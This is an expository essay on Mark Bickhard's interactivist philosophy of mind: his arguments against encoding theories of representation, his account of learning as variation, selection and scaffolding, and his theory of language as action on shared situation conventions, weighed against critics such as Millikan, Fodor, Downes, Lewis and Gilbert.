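# Mark Bickhard's interactivist account of learning and language

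## Background: representation as anticipation

Interactivism is a theory of how minds represent the world. Mark Bickhard, a theoretical psychologist and philosopher at Lehigh University, began developing it in the early 1970s and later extended it to learning, language, emotion and the nature of persons. Representation here means any state or activity of an organism that is about something and can be true or false of it, from a person's belief that it is raining to a frog's readiness to catch a fly. Most theories in psychology and cognitive science hold that a state inside the organism represents a thing outside by corresponding to it, because the thing causes the state, resembles it or reliably varies with it. Bickhard thinks no such correspondence could make a state represent anything. In his view, an organism represents its surroundings through anticipation, by being ready for what it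 could do in them and for how those actions would go.

Bickhard took his doctorate in human development at the University of Chicago in 1973, with a dissertation called *A Model of Developmental and Psychological Processes* (*Vita*, 2016). He taught educational psychology at the University of Texas at Austin, then moved to Lehigh in 1990 to take a chair that Norman Melchert and the psychologist Donald T. Campbell had created (*Mark Bickhard's Home Page*). Bickhard took up Donald Campbell's evolutionary view of knowledge. He published a book on language in 1980, one with the developmental psychologist Robert L. Campbell in 1986, and one on artificial intelligence with Loren Terveen in 1995. *The Whole Person* (Academic Press, 2025) brings the work together in nearly 500 pages. In its preface, Bickhard explains that he never set out to build a system. His early positions contradicted the standard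 ones in neighbouring fields, so he had to either give his up or work out replacements for the standard ones.

### Encodings and the circularity argument

An encoding, in Bickhard's sense, is a stand-in that gets its meaning from another representation. In Morse code, for example, three dots stand for the letter S. Bickhard points out in *Interactivism*, a 2009 handbook chapter, that this is useful because dots can be sent along a telegraph wire and letters cannot. But the dots stand for S only to people who already represent the dots, the letter and the rule that connects them, so the code changes the form of a representation without adding a new one.

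Bickhard's second example shows the same dependence without a human convention like Morse code. Physicists count neutrinos in a detector down a mine, and the count varies lawfully with the fusion processes in the sun. That relation holds whether or not anyone knows of it, but a person can learn about the sun from the count only if they already represent neutrinos, fusion and the link between them.

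Suppose that every representation were an encoding. Each would take its content (what it represents the world as being like) from another representation, which would take its own from a third, and so on. Since no representation in the chain would have content independently of the others, none would have any content. Bickhard concludes that encodings, which certainly exist, cannot be the first representations. He uses the term "encodingism" for the contrary assumption that all representation consists of encodings. He sees the same assumption behind the ideas that learning stamps the world's regularities into a passive mind and that utterances are coded thoughts.

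A defender of correspondence will say that the lowest-level representations get their content from causal or informational links to the world, not from other representations. Bickhard replies that there are too many such links. When someone looks at a table, their brain activity is causally linked to the retina, the light, the surface of the table, the table a minute ago, the trees that supplied the wood and the sun that fed the trees. Something has to single out the table. The organism cannot do this by representing the table, because that ability is what needs explaining. An onlooker who knows about both the brain and the table could do it, but then the onlooker's representations need explaining. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had similarly argued that representations cannot be copies of the world, because one would already have to know what the world is like to construct a copy.

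Bickhard argues that calling the basic representations innate does not explain their origin. There were no representations some thirteen billion years ago, so the first ones must have arisen from things that represented nothing. If evolution could produce representations this way, a further argument is needed to show that a developing brain could not.

These replies show that a correspondence alone does not determine what a representation is about, but they do not rule out a theory that adds something to the correspondence, such as a biological function. The most serious rival to interactivism is a theory of this kind.

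### Error, and error that the organism can detect

Bickhard's other main argument concerns mistakes. Suppose that a state of someone's brain represents cows because it stands in the right correspondence to cows, and that on a dark night a horse sets it off. If the right correspondence is present, the representation exists and is correct. If it is absent, there is no representation. The theory therefore can't account for a representation that exists but is false.

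The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed identifying such errors by a one-way dependence. Horses set off the cow state only because cows do, whereas cows would set it off even if horses never did, so on Fodor's account the response to a horse is the error. Bickhard answers with the example of a poison molecule that mimics a neurotransmitter. The poison docks at a receptor only because the receptor fits the neurotransmitter, and the dependence does not run the other way. Yet the receptor represents nothing, truly or falsely, so Fodor has at best described a kind of malfunction.

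Bickhard also argues that a theory of representation should allow for system-detectable error, meaning error that the organism or machine can discover for itself, because learning depends on it. An animal that learns from a mistake changes its behaviour because something went wrong. If only an onlooker could compare the animal's representation with the facts, the mistake would have no effect inside the animal and so could not guide a correction. Animals and people do learn from their mistakes, and Bickhard takes this to refute any theory that makes such detection impossible.

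Bickhard's fuller statement of the theory, *The Interactivist Model* (2009), ties this demand to an old sceptical argument. The sceptic says that to find out whether my representation of the world is true, I would have to step outside myself and compare it with the world. Bickhard thinks a correspondence theorist cannot answer this, because looking at the world again only produces another representation that is just as open to doubt. To answer the sceptic, he needs a kind of representation that an organism can check from the inside.

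### The frog

The simplest case Bickhard considers comes from Donald Campbell. A bacterium keeps swimming while it is heading up a sugar gradient and tumbles when it is heading down one. Detection triggers the action directly, so the bacterium has nothing to choose between. A frog, however, might face two flies, a worm, and the shadow of a hawk that it could escape by jumping into the water. It must keep track of what it could do so that it can select among the possibilities, and he places the origin of representation in these indications of possible actions.

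An interaction between the frog and its surroundings ends in one of two internal states, A or B. The environment counts as A-type or B-type depending on that state, but nothing in state A describes what an A-type environment contains. Bickhard calls this way of sorting environments "differentiation", and it does not yet represent anything about them. For the frog to survive, A-type environments must contain flies most of the time, but the frog does not need to represent that fact.

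State A becomes useful when, through evolution or learning, it sets up an indication that tongue-flicking and eating are possible here. The indication attributes something to the present situation, so it can be true or false. The frog tests it by flicking its tongue. If the interaction departs from the course the frog was prepared for, the indication was false, and the frog's own processes register the failure.

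This is how Bickhard escapes the sceptic's demand. The frog compares an anticipated course of its own activity with the actual one. Both are inside the frog, so it needs no second, independent view of the fly. The world still affects the result of the comparison, because how the activity goes depends partly on what is outside the frog.

The circularity argument does not apply to this account either. An indication that the frog can eat presupposes the conditions under which the attempt would succeed, and Bickhard takes those conditions to be the indication's content. The content is implicit, in that the frog does not represent the conditions explicitly, but no interpreter has to attach it, because nothing could indicate that action without presupposing them. The control processes that set up the indication are not themselves representations, so a first representation could arise without earlier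 ones.

Bickhard can therefore accept what physiologists have found about "sensory encoding" while rejecting the term. A neuron that responds to lines or sound frequencies helps an animal differentiate environments, and the trained responses of a neural network also differentiate environments, but on his view neither represents lines or sounds. Mirski and Bickhard (2019) repeated this criticism of encoding accounts in *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor*, a reply to a critique of the coding metaphor in neuroscience.

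The frog's check is coarse. A frog that misses its meal has evidence that something was wrong, but that evidence doesn't show whether the target had moved, was out of reach or was never a fly. Success can also mislead, since frogs in laboratories will snap at small metal pellets, and a pellet satisfies the frog's anticipation if that anticipation ends with swallowing. Bickhard asks only that detection of error be possible, "however fallibly and occasionally", and the frog meets that standard.

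### Situation knowledge and the toy block

A readiness to flick the tongue is much simpler than the thought of a physical object. Bickhard uses three properties of indications to explain how representation can get from one to the other. Indications branch, because an organism can have several options at once. They are conditional, because even when no fly is present, the frog is organised so that a fly would set up the indication. In more complex animals they also chain together, because one action can create the conditions for the next. For example, someone can get a drink from the refrigerator only after opening the door.

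Indications can branch and chain to form a web, which Bickhard calls situation knowledge. The web indicates what the organism could do now and what each action would make possible next. It constantly goes out of date as the organism and other things move and as time passes. Bickhard calls the continual updating apperception.

A child's toy block illustrates how such a web can represent an object. The block offers many possible interactions, such as looking at each face, turning it, chewing it and dropping it. The child can get from any of these to any other through an intermediate step, such as turning the block over to see its back. These possibilities also survive many changes, though burning the block would destroy them. If the child goes next door or puts the block away, the same interactions can be reached again by coming back or opening the toy box. On this account, to represent the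 block is to have a cluster of possible interactions that can all be reached from one another and that stay together through changes like these. Bickhard takes this analysis from Piaget and restates it in his own terms.

Abstractions such as the number three look harder to explain, because nobody can physically manipulate them. Bickhard imagines a system that tries an action three times before giving up, and a second system that interacts with the first as the first interacts with the world. The second system could differentiate the property of doing something three times, and so come to represent it. He offers this as a sketch of how an account might go.

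The missed fly counts as a failure only against some standard, and Bickhard finds that standard in systems that must act to keep existing. An atom can persist in isolation, but a candle flame lasts only while it keeps itself hot and draws in fresh oxygen. The bacterium also changes what it does when conditions change. Whatever helps such a system continue is a success for that system, and whatever undermines it is a failure, regardless of what any observer wants.

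### Millikan's alternative

The philosopher Ruth Millikan also starts from biological function but reaches a different theory of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* groups her theory with others that derive the norms of representation from the norms of function. A kidney has the function of filtering blood because earlier kidneys were selected for doing so, and a diseased kidney still has that function. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) stresses that a thing may be unable to perform the function it has.

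The same distinction allows for false representations. On this approach, what a signal represents depends on its user, which may be a part of the organism or another animal. David Papineau's example in *Teleosemantics* (2016) is a monkey's alarm call, whose truth condition is the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive. This suggests that the state behind the frog's tongue-flick represents food, since flicking helped the frog's ancestors when food was there. A frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it as food, even if the frog never finds out.

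Bickhard grants that Millikan can explain error in this way. His first objection is that her kind of content makes no difference to what an animal does. A lion that came together by chance, molecule for molecule the same as a lion in the zoo, would have no ancestors, so on Millikan's theory its organs would have no functions and its brain states no content. Yet the two lions would behave identically. His second objection is that no animal has access to its evolutionary history, so if that history fixes content, the animal has no access to its own content and cannot detect its own errors. He says the same of Fred Dretske's theory, which grounds content in an individual's history of learning.

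The lion is a problem for anyone who wants content to be among the present causes of behaviour, but less so for a theorist who uses content to explain why the animal has such a mechanism in the first place. The second objection assumes that a learner must have access to the content of its representations, which Millikan's side can deny. A frog that swallows a pellet stays hungry, and the hunger could change what it does next time without any comparison of content with fact. Learning from error does require something in the animal to register failure, but Bickhard would need a further argument to show that what is registered also determines what the animal represents. He can at least claim that his account is simpler, since in it the anticipation that fails is the representation.

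### The reception of *The Whole Person*

The 2025 book sets this account of representation inside a general metaphysics. Bickhard argues that the world consists of processes and their organisation, with no ultimate particles or substances, and that this allows new properties such as function, truth and falsity to emerge. He then discusses emotion, consciousness, language, rationality and ethics.

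Lars-Gunnar Lundh, a psychologist at Lund University, reviewed the book under its own title, *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* (Lundh, 2025). He accepts much of it, finding the case against encodingism persuasive and regarding the argument for process models as perhaps the most important thing in the book. He also draws a useful comparison with James Gibson, the psychologist of perception, who held that animals perceive what their surroundings offer them for action. Gibson had raised similar objections to mental representations and dropped the notion, but Bickhard keeps it and treats representing as an activity.

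In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) draw on Bickhard's account of normativity to argue that a computational description of a brain, even one tied closely to neural mechanisms, does not make the brain's states significant for the brain itself. Their subject is consciousness, however, and one can criticize computational theories of consciousness without accepting that representation is anticipation.

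Lundh complains that the book repeats itself, leans heavily towards cognitive science and, above all, has little to offer on sentience, the capacity for sensations and feelings such as pain, thirst and pleasure. Bickhard describes experience as a flow of anticipating and holds that its felt qualities become explicit only in reflection. Lundh takes this to imply that only animals capable of reflection have feelings, which would exclude many creatures that most researchers in the area consider sentient. The objection comes close to the centre of the theory, because hunger and pain are among the most obvious ways an animal could register that an action has failed.

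## Learning as variation and selection, from 1974

### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1974 Donald Campbell published an essay called *Evolutionary Epistemology*, his name for the view that knowledge grows much as species adapt. Organisms vary, the environment eliminates some, and the rest reproduce. Campbell held that the same pattern, which he called blind variation and selective retention, produces every gain in knowledge, from a bacterium finding food to a scientist finding a law. A learner tries responses or ideas without knowing which will work, and keeps those that survive testing.

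The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* lists the ten levels at which Donald Campbell's essay finds variation and selection. They run from organisms without memory through habit, instinct, imitation and language to science. A later level often shortens the search at an earlier one. For example, an animal that sees a wall doesn't have to find it by bumping into it, and an animal that watches another one fail need not repeat the failure. Campbell argued that blind trials produced these shortcuts, and that the shortcuts also work by trial and elimination.

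"Blind" means that the learner does not know in advance which trials will succeed. Some trials can still be more likely than others. Some genetic mutations, for example, are much more common than others, but not because they would help the organism. Learners can also use expertise, so their trials are blind only where they go beyond what the learner already knows. A mechanic checks the most likely faults first, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* follows Donald Campbell in explaining such expectations as the product of earlier trial and error.

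This makes the theory hard to refute. If someone solves a new problem at the first attempt, Donald Campbell can credit knowledge from earlier trials, and if nobody can find those trials, he can place them in the evolutionary past. Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, admits that the theory can sound true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried, but thinks one can also state it in a form that evidence could contradict. The claim that the shortcuts work by trial and elimination is easier to test, because a psychologist could look for the trials while a person is perceiving or thinking.

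Bickhard completed *Variations in Variation and Selection* (2003), a joint paper with Donald Campbell, after Campbell died in 1996. They argue that selection explains fit in general, so its use outside biology does not depend on an analogy with biology. If something regularly meets a requirement, luck is a poor explanation. Prior guidance might explain it, but then the guidance fits the requirement too, and that fit also needs explaining. This chain of explanations can end only in luck or in selection. One of their examples is gravel on a road. Passing tyres knock the stones about in no particular direction, but a stone in the road soon moves again, whereas a stone at the edge stays there. Gravel therefore collects at the edges, although nothing steers it there and stones do not reproduce.

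The argument shows that selection must have occurred somewhere in the history of any reliable guide, but not that it occurred in the learner. Evolution could have selected a brain that picks up certain facts without trial and error of its own. To rule this out, Bickhard needs an argument about what learning produces, and he takes it from his account of representation.

### From interaction to trial and error

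The argument appears in its shortest form in Bickhard's *Functional Scaffolding and Self Scaffolding*. It has five steps:

1. Knowledge is a way of organising interaction, as in the case of the toy block.
2. The world cannot stamp such an organisation into a passive mind.
3. The learner must therefore construct it.
4. A learner without foresight will get some constructions wrong.
5. The learner must therefore try its constructions out, and discard or change those that lead to error.

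The opening claim is interactivism, so a reader who prefers Millikan's theory of content can reject the argument there. In *Topologies of Learning and Development*, Bickhard and Robert Campbell (1996) try instead to derive interactivism from the nature of learning. They argue that a learner should change only when something has gone wrong, since changing what works risks spoiling it. They then use the argument from system-detectable error to conclude that only anticipations are open to learning, because a learner can discover errors only in its own anticipations. This leaves the same gap as before between what the learner registers as a failure and what it represents.

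Bickhard's case for learning as variation and selection depends mainly on the claim that the world cannot stamp knowledge into a mind. In *Learning is Scaffolded Construction*, he traces the opposite view to Aristotle, who compared perception to the mark that a signet ring leaves in wax. Modern theories replace the ring with light that sets off activity in the retina. Theories of induction replace the single impression with what Bickhard describes as "a scratching into the wax over time". He thinks neither change helps. Wax pressed against a bicycle takes on its shape, but the shape does not include what a rider must be ready to do when the bicycle leans. Even recognition requires more than an imprint. Bickhard and Robert Campbell point out that a single picture of a chair cannot represent chairs in general, because the learner must also be prepared to group it with other chairs.

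Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, argued in *Naming Does Not Necessitate Existence* (2007) that a brain is nothing like wax. When light strikes a nerve cell, he wrote, the effects spread and reflect like ripples on water. Repeated perceptions build connections between neurons that alter the effects of later perceptions, just as repeated waves build sandbars that alter later waves. He concluded that the world could, after all, impress a competent interaction system on a passive mind. Bickhard replied that talk of ripples does not address interaction.

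Downes has a stronger case than this answer allows. Someone who has often heard thunder after lightning will brace for it at the next flash, perhaps without ever having been wrong about it. Repeated exposure seems to have produced the anticipation. But the comparison with ripples doesn't explain why such changes should be useful. Unlike a sandbar shaped by waves, someone who braces for thunder can be right or wrong about what is coming. Bickhard can therefore treat each new expectation as a trial that might fail in the next storm.

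Bickhard and Robert Campbell add that a system with no outputs can change to reflect the statistics of its inputs, but only in ways its design already allows. An animal's inherited brain also limits how it can change, so this point does not separate learning from imprinting. The argument works against the idea of a mind imprinted like wax, but it is weaker against a brain whose own activity turns repeated experience into expectations. In such a brain, much of each trial comes from the world, and error only corrects the trial.

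### Induction and innate concepts

Donald Campbell used "inductive" for any gain in knowledge, so he could write that blind variation underlies all inductive achievements. Bickhard argues against induction in a narrower sense, the idea that repeated inputs can form a new representation. Seeing a hundred black ravens may make a person more confident that all ravens are black, but only if they can already represent ravens and blackness. Bickhard's argument is compatible with evidence supporting an existing belief in this way, but he denies that the repetition could have given the person a first representation of ravens.

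The denial rests on the circularity argument, which holds that nobody could acquire a new basic encoding without already having its content. An encoding theory does allow new combinations, so someone who can represent horses and horns can form the idea of a unicorn, but these combinations add no new basic representations.

Fodor accepted that learning cannot add basic concepts to the ones people already have, and concluded that the basic concepts are innate. Downes gives the example of the electric typewriter, which on Fodor's view people can think about because they were born with the capacity to represent it. But in a 1980 remark quoted by Bickhard and Robert Campbell, Fodor said that the argument "has to be wrong" and that there must be some notion of learning unlike any that people had imagined. Bickhard and Campbell offer construction by variation and selection as an alternative.

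They also argue that basic encodings could not be innate, because if creating one is logically impossible, evolution cannot do it either. A follower of Fodor could reply that only *learning* a basic concept is impossible. Natural selection and brain growth do not involve reasoning from evidence, so they might produce a concept without needing it beforehand. This reply fails if basic encodings are incoherent however they arise, as the circularity argument claims, so the case against innate concepts depends on that argument.

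### Construction without a constructor

If the world does not impress the organisation on the learner and the learner is not born with it, the learner has to construct it. Downes thought this led to a dilemma. If learners do the constructing themselves, their minds must already be complex enough to do it. If someone else does it, learners must already be able to make sense of what that person provides. Bickhard replied that biological evolution is "proof in principle" that complex things can arise without a constructor. Downes answered that evolution produces things such as ducks, which are not true and do not represent anything.

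Bickhard's reply answers the worry about complexity, because a simple process that varies what it has and keeps what survives can build something far more complex than it started with. The point about ducks is a different objection, which comes from Downes's doubt that truth and representation exist in nature at all. On Bickhard's account, a construction represents something because it anticipates an interaction, so he does not need selection to create truth or representation. Selection explains how the learner comes to have anticipations that are mostly right.

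Bickhard and Robert Campbell argue that learning must involve error, because learners who always knew in advance what to construct would have had to acquire that knowledge too, and so on without end. Some constructions must therefore have been blind, made without knowing in advance what to construct. They say that learning is usually not blind, and that pure trial and error is the limiting case. A learner's constructions could come to fit the world through luck or selection, so if they fit too regularly for luck to explain, selection must be involved.

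Piaget agreed that learners construct their knowledge, but according to Bickhard, Piaget thought variation and selection were too weak to explain rationality and logical necessity. Suppose a child finds that whenever one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. At some point the child sees that this must be true, but trial and error seems to show only that the rule has not failed yet. Piaget proposed that a child's mental operations tend towards closed systems, in which combining any two operations gives another operation in the same system. One kind of closed system is the mathematical group, which has some of its properties necessarily.

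Bickhard and Robert Campbell reply that a child's thinking could have a necessary property without the child knowing of the property or knowing that it is necessary. They add that Piaget described what the constructions tend towards but never the process that makes them. This weakens Piaget's explanation more than his objection. *Learning is Scaffolded Construction* suggests a possible answer. Bickhard remarks there that people understand a right answer only if they understand how it avoids the relevant errors, so the child might learn why each alternative fails. But a child who finds that several alternatives failed has not yet seen that every alternative must fail, so the objection still needs an answer.

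Time is also a problem, because a child has only one brain and a few years to learn, whereas evolution could fail across billions of years and vast numbers of organisms. Downes complained that learners would have to construct all the failures as well as the successes. Bickhard told him to "get used to it", since evolution makes many errors too. The fuller answer is that learning becomes less blind as it goes on.

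### Making use of earlier solutions

Learners can build new constructions out of old ones, which Bickhard calls recursive constructivism. A child who can already count has part of what addition requires. The more someone has learned about a subject, the easier it usually is to learn more, although an old construction can also lead learning in a poor direction and hinder it. Methods of construction can change too, as when a geometry student learns ways of solving problems along with the answers. Piaget allowed for the reuse of constructions, but in his theory the basic process of development stays the same throughout life.

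Old constructions help with a new problem only if the learner can find the relevant one. Bickhard and Robert Campbell argue that finding it requires some measure of how near problems are to each other. The learner has to find an old problem close to the new one, then try a solution that differs from the old solution in the way the new problem differs from the old one.

The idea of nearness here comes from topology, a branch of mathematics in which points are near, roughly, when they belong to the same sets. Topology does not require a numerical distance, and often no such number would make sense. It is unclear how far riding a tricycle is from riding a bicycle, especially for someone who is still learning. Elements in the same row of the periodic table are related differently from elements in the same column, so no single distance describes both relationships.

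Psychologists and AI researchers have often measured nearness by shared features. In Amos Tversky's version, shared features count towards similarity and unshared ones count against it. Bickhard and Robert Campbell object that someone has to supply the features beforehand, so the measure cannot explain how a learner discovers a new kind of similarity. They draw on the psychologist Benny Shanon, who argued in 1988 that people often identify features only after they have judged two things to be alike. For example, each aunt looking at a newborn sees the features of one of her own ancestors, so the face has no fixed list of features.

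Judgements of similarity also depend on the other items being compared. People asked to group Austria, Sweden, Poland and Hungary put Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaces Poland, they put Austria with Hungary. Tversky could explain this by giving more weight to political features in the first list and to geographical ones in the second. Shanon replies that the possible contexts are unlimited, so the learner would need an infinite list of features in advance.

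Bickhard and Robert Campbell propose overlap between constructive processes in place of features. They think that the brain sets up each way of functioning afresh when needed, a process they call microgenesis, rather than retrieving finished skills from a store. Two constructions are near each other to the extent that the brain uses the same processes to set them up. In word association, for example, if some of the preparation for producing one word lasts for a moment, the easiest words to produce next will be those that share that preparation. One word will then tend to bring up another, although the brain stores no link between them.

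On this proposal, learning changes the set-up process itself. Success stabilises the process at that point and error destabilises it, so old solutions remain part of the process that produces new ones. A learner who sets up a new problem much like an old one will tend to reach a similar solution. If the brain instead stored old solutions as finished programs, they would not influence the construction of new ones in this way.

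The proposal needs no ready-made list of features, but it does not guarantee that the resulting nearness is useful. Two school problems about trains may use much the same processes and still require different methods. Selection would have to reshape the set-up process until the overlap reflected what matters for solving the problems, and Bickhard and Robert Campbell leave open how selection could operate on such a process. They also assume, for the sake of illustration, that the preparation for a word persists and that the brain saves effort.

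Bickhard and Robert Campbell cite some experimental evidence that people often need extensive hints before they notice an analogy that the experimenter finds obvious. The two suggest that people need these hints because they lack the neatly encoded structures that the experimenter attributes to them. But people might have such structures and fail to recall the right one, so the experiments are consistent with both theories.

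### Scaffolding

Some skills are hard to learn because the steps towards them achieve nothing by themselves, so trial and error eliminates these steps before the learner can build on them. Bickhard uses the term scaffolding for blocking some of the selection pressures that would eliminate useful intermediate constructions.

A made-up example, not one of Bickhard's, shows how much testing the parts of a skill separately can reduce the number of trials. Suppose a skill has four parts, with ten options for each, only one of which is right. A learner who can test only the whole skill may need up to 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 trials. A learner who can test each part alone needs at most 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40, because they can keep each correct part while working on the next. This reduction depends on the parts being independent. If the right way to steer a bicycle depends on how the rider is balancing,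 practising the two separately may preserve the wrong habits.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Jerome Bruner introduced the metaphor of scaffolding for cases in which a more competent person supplies coordination that a child lacks and the child gradually takes it over. Bickhard regards this as one way of blocking selection pressures. Others are to start with simple or idealised cases, to break a problem into smaller ones, or to use help that will not always be available. His broader definition includes self-scaffolding, because learners can choose an easier problem first even though they cannot supply themselves with knowledge they lack. They may choose badly, so self-scaffolding is also subject to trial and error. Bickhard puts self-scaffolding skills at the centre of learning to learn, and thinks education should make them a primary goal even though they differ between subjects.

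He also wants teachers to pay more attention to errors, because students can learn the right answers and keep their old misunderstandings. In *Learning is Scaffolded Construction* he cites a 1993 dissertation by P. Wu at the University of Texas at Austin, which compared two ways of teaching evolutionary theory. One curriculum presented the current theory. The other followed the theory's history, emphasizing scientists' mistakes and their reasons for rejecting them, and it produced significantly better understanding. The comparison supports teaching a theory's history together with its errors, but it did not separate the effects of the two. It also did not test whether learning works by variation and selection, since students could benefit from hearing about other people's mistakes even if learning worked in some other way.

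Most scaffolds are temporary, but Bickhard thinks some must stay in place because people could not manage certain activities without them. He argues that social organisation and language both have properties of these permanent scaffolds.

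## Language as action on shared understandings, from 1980

### How two views of a situation can fit together

In *Cognition, Convention and Communication*, Bickhard (1980) built a theory of language on a difference between objects and people. Someone who looks at a rock can see most of what they could do with it. Other people are harder to judge, because what one person can do with another depends on how the other sees the situation.

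Suppose Ben thinks Ann is angry with him. Even if she isn't, she has to allow for his belief when she decides what to say. How he will act also depends on how he thinks she sees him. Neither can settle what the situation is without knowing the other's view of it. Bickhard points out in *The Social Ontology of Persons* that both have an interest in resolving this problem, since each needs to know what the other might do.

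They resolve it when their views fit together. Bickhard calls this a fixed point, the mathematical term for a value that a function leaves unchanged. He explains this in words, but symbols may make it clearer. Let *a* be Ann's view of the situation and *b* be Ben's. Ann forms her view from Ben's by a rule *f*, and Ben forms his from hers by a rule *g*. The two views are stable when *a* = *f*(*b*) and *b* = *g*(*a*), because then neither person has a reason to revise. Ann and Ben can be in this state without working through an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

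A situation convention is an understanding of this kind in which the participants' views are mutually compatible, though not necessarily identical. A customer and a shop assistant expect to do different things, but their expectations fit together. A con artist, by contrast, only keeps up the appearance of a shared understanding, knowing that the victim's view is false.

### Lewis, Gilbert and the Tuesday lunch

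Bickhard adapted the idea of convention from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* appeared in 1969. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which several outcomes would suit everyone and people mainly need to arrive at the same one. For example, drivers can all keep right or all keep left. He defined a convention roughly as a regularity in behaviour that solves such a problem. He wanted to show that language could be conventional even though people could not have used language to agree on its first conventions.

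Bickhard illustrates the point with two people who happen to meet at a restaurant one Tuesday and enjoy their lunch. The next Tuesday each wonders whether the other will be there, and both turn up. After a few more weeks they expect to meet, so they have a convention that neither proposed. A situation convention can be stable without being accurate. If each dislikes the food and goes only because the other seems to like it, their views are still compatible and the lunches continue.

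In *Social Ontology as Convention*, Bickhard keeps Lewis's idea of coordination but drops the requirement of regular behaviour. During a conversation, everyone present may know whom the next "she" will refer to. That understanding solves a coordination problem, though it may last a few seconds and never recur. Bickhard needs this momentary understanding because it is what the next utterance acts on. Lewis could reply that regularities in pronoun use explain each case, but they do not by themselves specify what these people understand at that moment.

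Bickhard also objects to explaining shared understanding by explicit beliefs. On the usual analysis, if Ann and Ben are out for a walk together, each must believe that they are walking together, that the other believes this, that the other believes that they believe it, and so on. Nobody holds endlessly many explicit beliefs, and toddlers and pets have social relationships without such nested beliefs. Bickhard replaces these beliefs with implicit presuppositions. The frog's readiness to eat presupposes conditions that the frog never represents explicitly. Similarly, Ann's readiness to fall into step with Ben presupposes that he will treat this as a walk together, and she has to think about it only if something goes wrong.

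This objection is weaker against Lewis than Bickhard suggests, because *Convention* describes the higher levels as a chain of implications, not as steps in anyone's actual reasoning. The remaining difference is that Lewis explains the levels by what people have reason to believe, while Bickhard explains them by what people's readiness to act presupposes.

Regular behaviour also doesn't explain why people hold each other to conventions. Suppose Ann relies on a neighbour taking his usual walk at the usual time. If he stays at home one day, she may be inconvenienced, but she has no complaint against him. If they had a convention of meeting on the path, she might have a complaint. According to Bickhard, this is because anyone who takes part in a convention implicitly presents themselves as competent, reliable and honest, so a failure reflects on them. This explains why Ann would feel let down,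 but it is less clear that it gives her neighbour an obligation, since people can present themselves as reliable without promising anything.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert attacked Lewis's step from precedent to convention in *On Social Facts* (1989). Past lunches give Ann a reason to come only if she expects Ben to come, and his reason depends likewise on expecting her. Gilbert argued that rational agents cannot escape this circle by appealing to precedent alone. Bickhard replies that she equates rationality with strict deduction and refuses to allow psychological assumptions as premises. Ordinary people presume that others will do what they did before, and when this sometimes proves wrong, they repair the misunderstanding.

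Bickhard's reply describes well how people come to have a regular lunch. It does not refute Gilbert's point about ideally rational agents, because it relies on habit and fallible expectation where Lewis relied on rationality. Bickhard can accept this, since he never needed ideal rationality. He also disagrees with Gilbert that people must think of themselves as a "we" before they can share a social situation. In his view, the problem of fitting their views together is already a joint one, and they seldom need to represent it as joint.

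### Utterances as operators

Bickhard treats an utterance as an action because, according to the circularity argument, a listener could decode a thought only by already having its content. In his account, the utterance acts directly on the situation convention rather than on the listener's mind. Bickhard argues that if it acted directly on the mind, it would be hard to explain how someone can understand a command without obeying it, or understand a statement without believing it. For example, when a sergeant orders a private to sweep the floor, the situation changes for both of them as soon as they understand the order, and standing still then counts as disobedience.

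This argument is not decisive, because a theory in which utterances act on minds could also distinguish recognising a command from deciding to obey it. Public acts such as calling a meeting to order give Bickhard a stronger case. The chair changes what everyone in the room can appropriately do next, and that change lies in how their understandings fit together, so no single listener's mind contains it. Bickhard accepts that the chair also changes individual minds, since the shared understanding depends on them.

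In *Beyond the mirror*, Allen, Mirski and Bickhard (2024) apply the account to small children. A toddler who shouts "no!" changes the situation because the child and the parent both take the shout as a demand that something stop. *Beyond the mirror* also reinterprets experiments in which an adult tells a child that an object is somewhere other than where the child's own experience suggests. Three-year-olds tend to go by what the adult says, and older children do not. The usual explanation is that three-year-olds are too trusting. *Beyond the mirror* proposes that the adult's claim changes their understanding directly, because they cannot yet evaluate an utterance separately from its effect. In other studies three-year-olds seem too sceptical, for instance about fantastical characters, and the paper proposes that they have too little experience of such things for an utterance to act on. The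 proposal fits both results but was made after them, so it still needs to be tested on a prediction that rival explanations do not make.

Bickhard compares an utterance to a mathematical function such as "add two", which turns 3 into 5 and 10 into 12. An utterance likewise turns one situation convention into another, and the result depends on the starting situation as well as the words. A teacher's gesture that ends a class may mean nothing at a bus stop. The name "John" refers to different people in different conversations. A waiter who says that the roast beef at table three needs water refers successfully to a customer.

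Some expressions give nearly the same result with any audience. Almost any audience will take "the Empire State Building" to refer to the same building, though only because they share the relevant knowledge. Bickhard compares this to a constant function, which returns the same value for every argument. He thinks that people who treat words as names for things take this limiting case as the normal one and also confuse the function with its value, as if a function that always returns 7 were the number 7.

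### The paycheck sentence

The difference between a function and its value matters in a sentence that Bickhard takes from a 1972 paper by the linguist Barbara Partee. Lauri Karttunen had introduced the sentence in 1969. The speaker calls "the man who gave his paycheck to his wife" wiser than "the man who gave it to his mistress". Listeners understand that the second man gave away his own paycheck, yet "it" seems to refer back to "his paycheck", which means the first man's.

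Bickhard, in *Language as an Interaction System*, explains the sentence as follows:

1. "The man who gave his paycheck to his wife" brings up a representation of one man. In that context, "his paycheck" picks out the paycheck belonging to him.
2. "The man who gave" brings up a second man and so changes the context.
3. "It" brings back the earlier way of picking something out, namely "his paycheck", and leaves behind the particular paycheck that it picked out before.
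4. In the new context, "his" goes with the second man, so the result is the second man's paycheck.

Let *P* be the function that maps each man to his paycheck, and call the first man *m* and the second *n*. The first half of the sentence yields *P*(*m*). The word "it" then reuses the function *P*, which yields *P*(*n*) when applied to the second man. If "it" repeated the value *P*(*m*) instead, the second man would be giving away the first man's money.

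Pronouns often pick out the same thing as an earlier phrase. If John lost a black pen yesterday and Bill found it today, "it" is the pen John lost. But in another of Partee's examples, "John couldn't catch a fish if it jumped into his lap", there is no particular fish for "it" to pick out. Bickhard concludes that speakers sometimes use words to refer to a particular thing, and that reference is not a property the words have by themselves.

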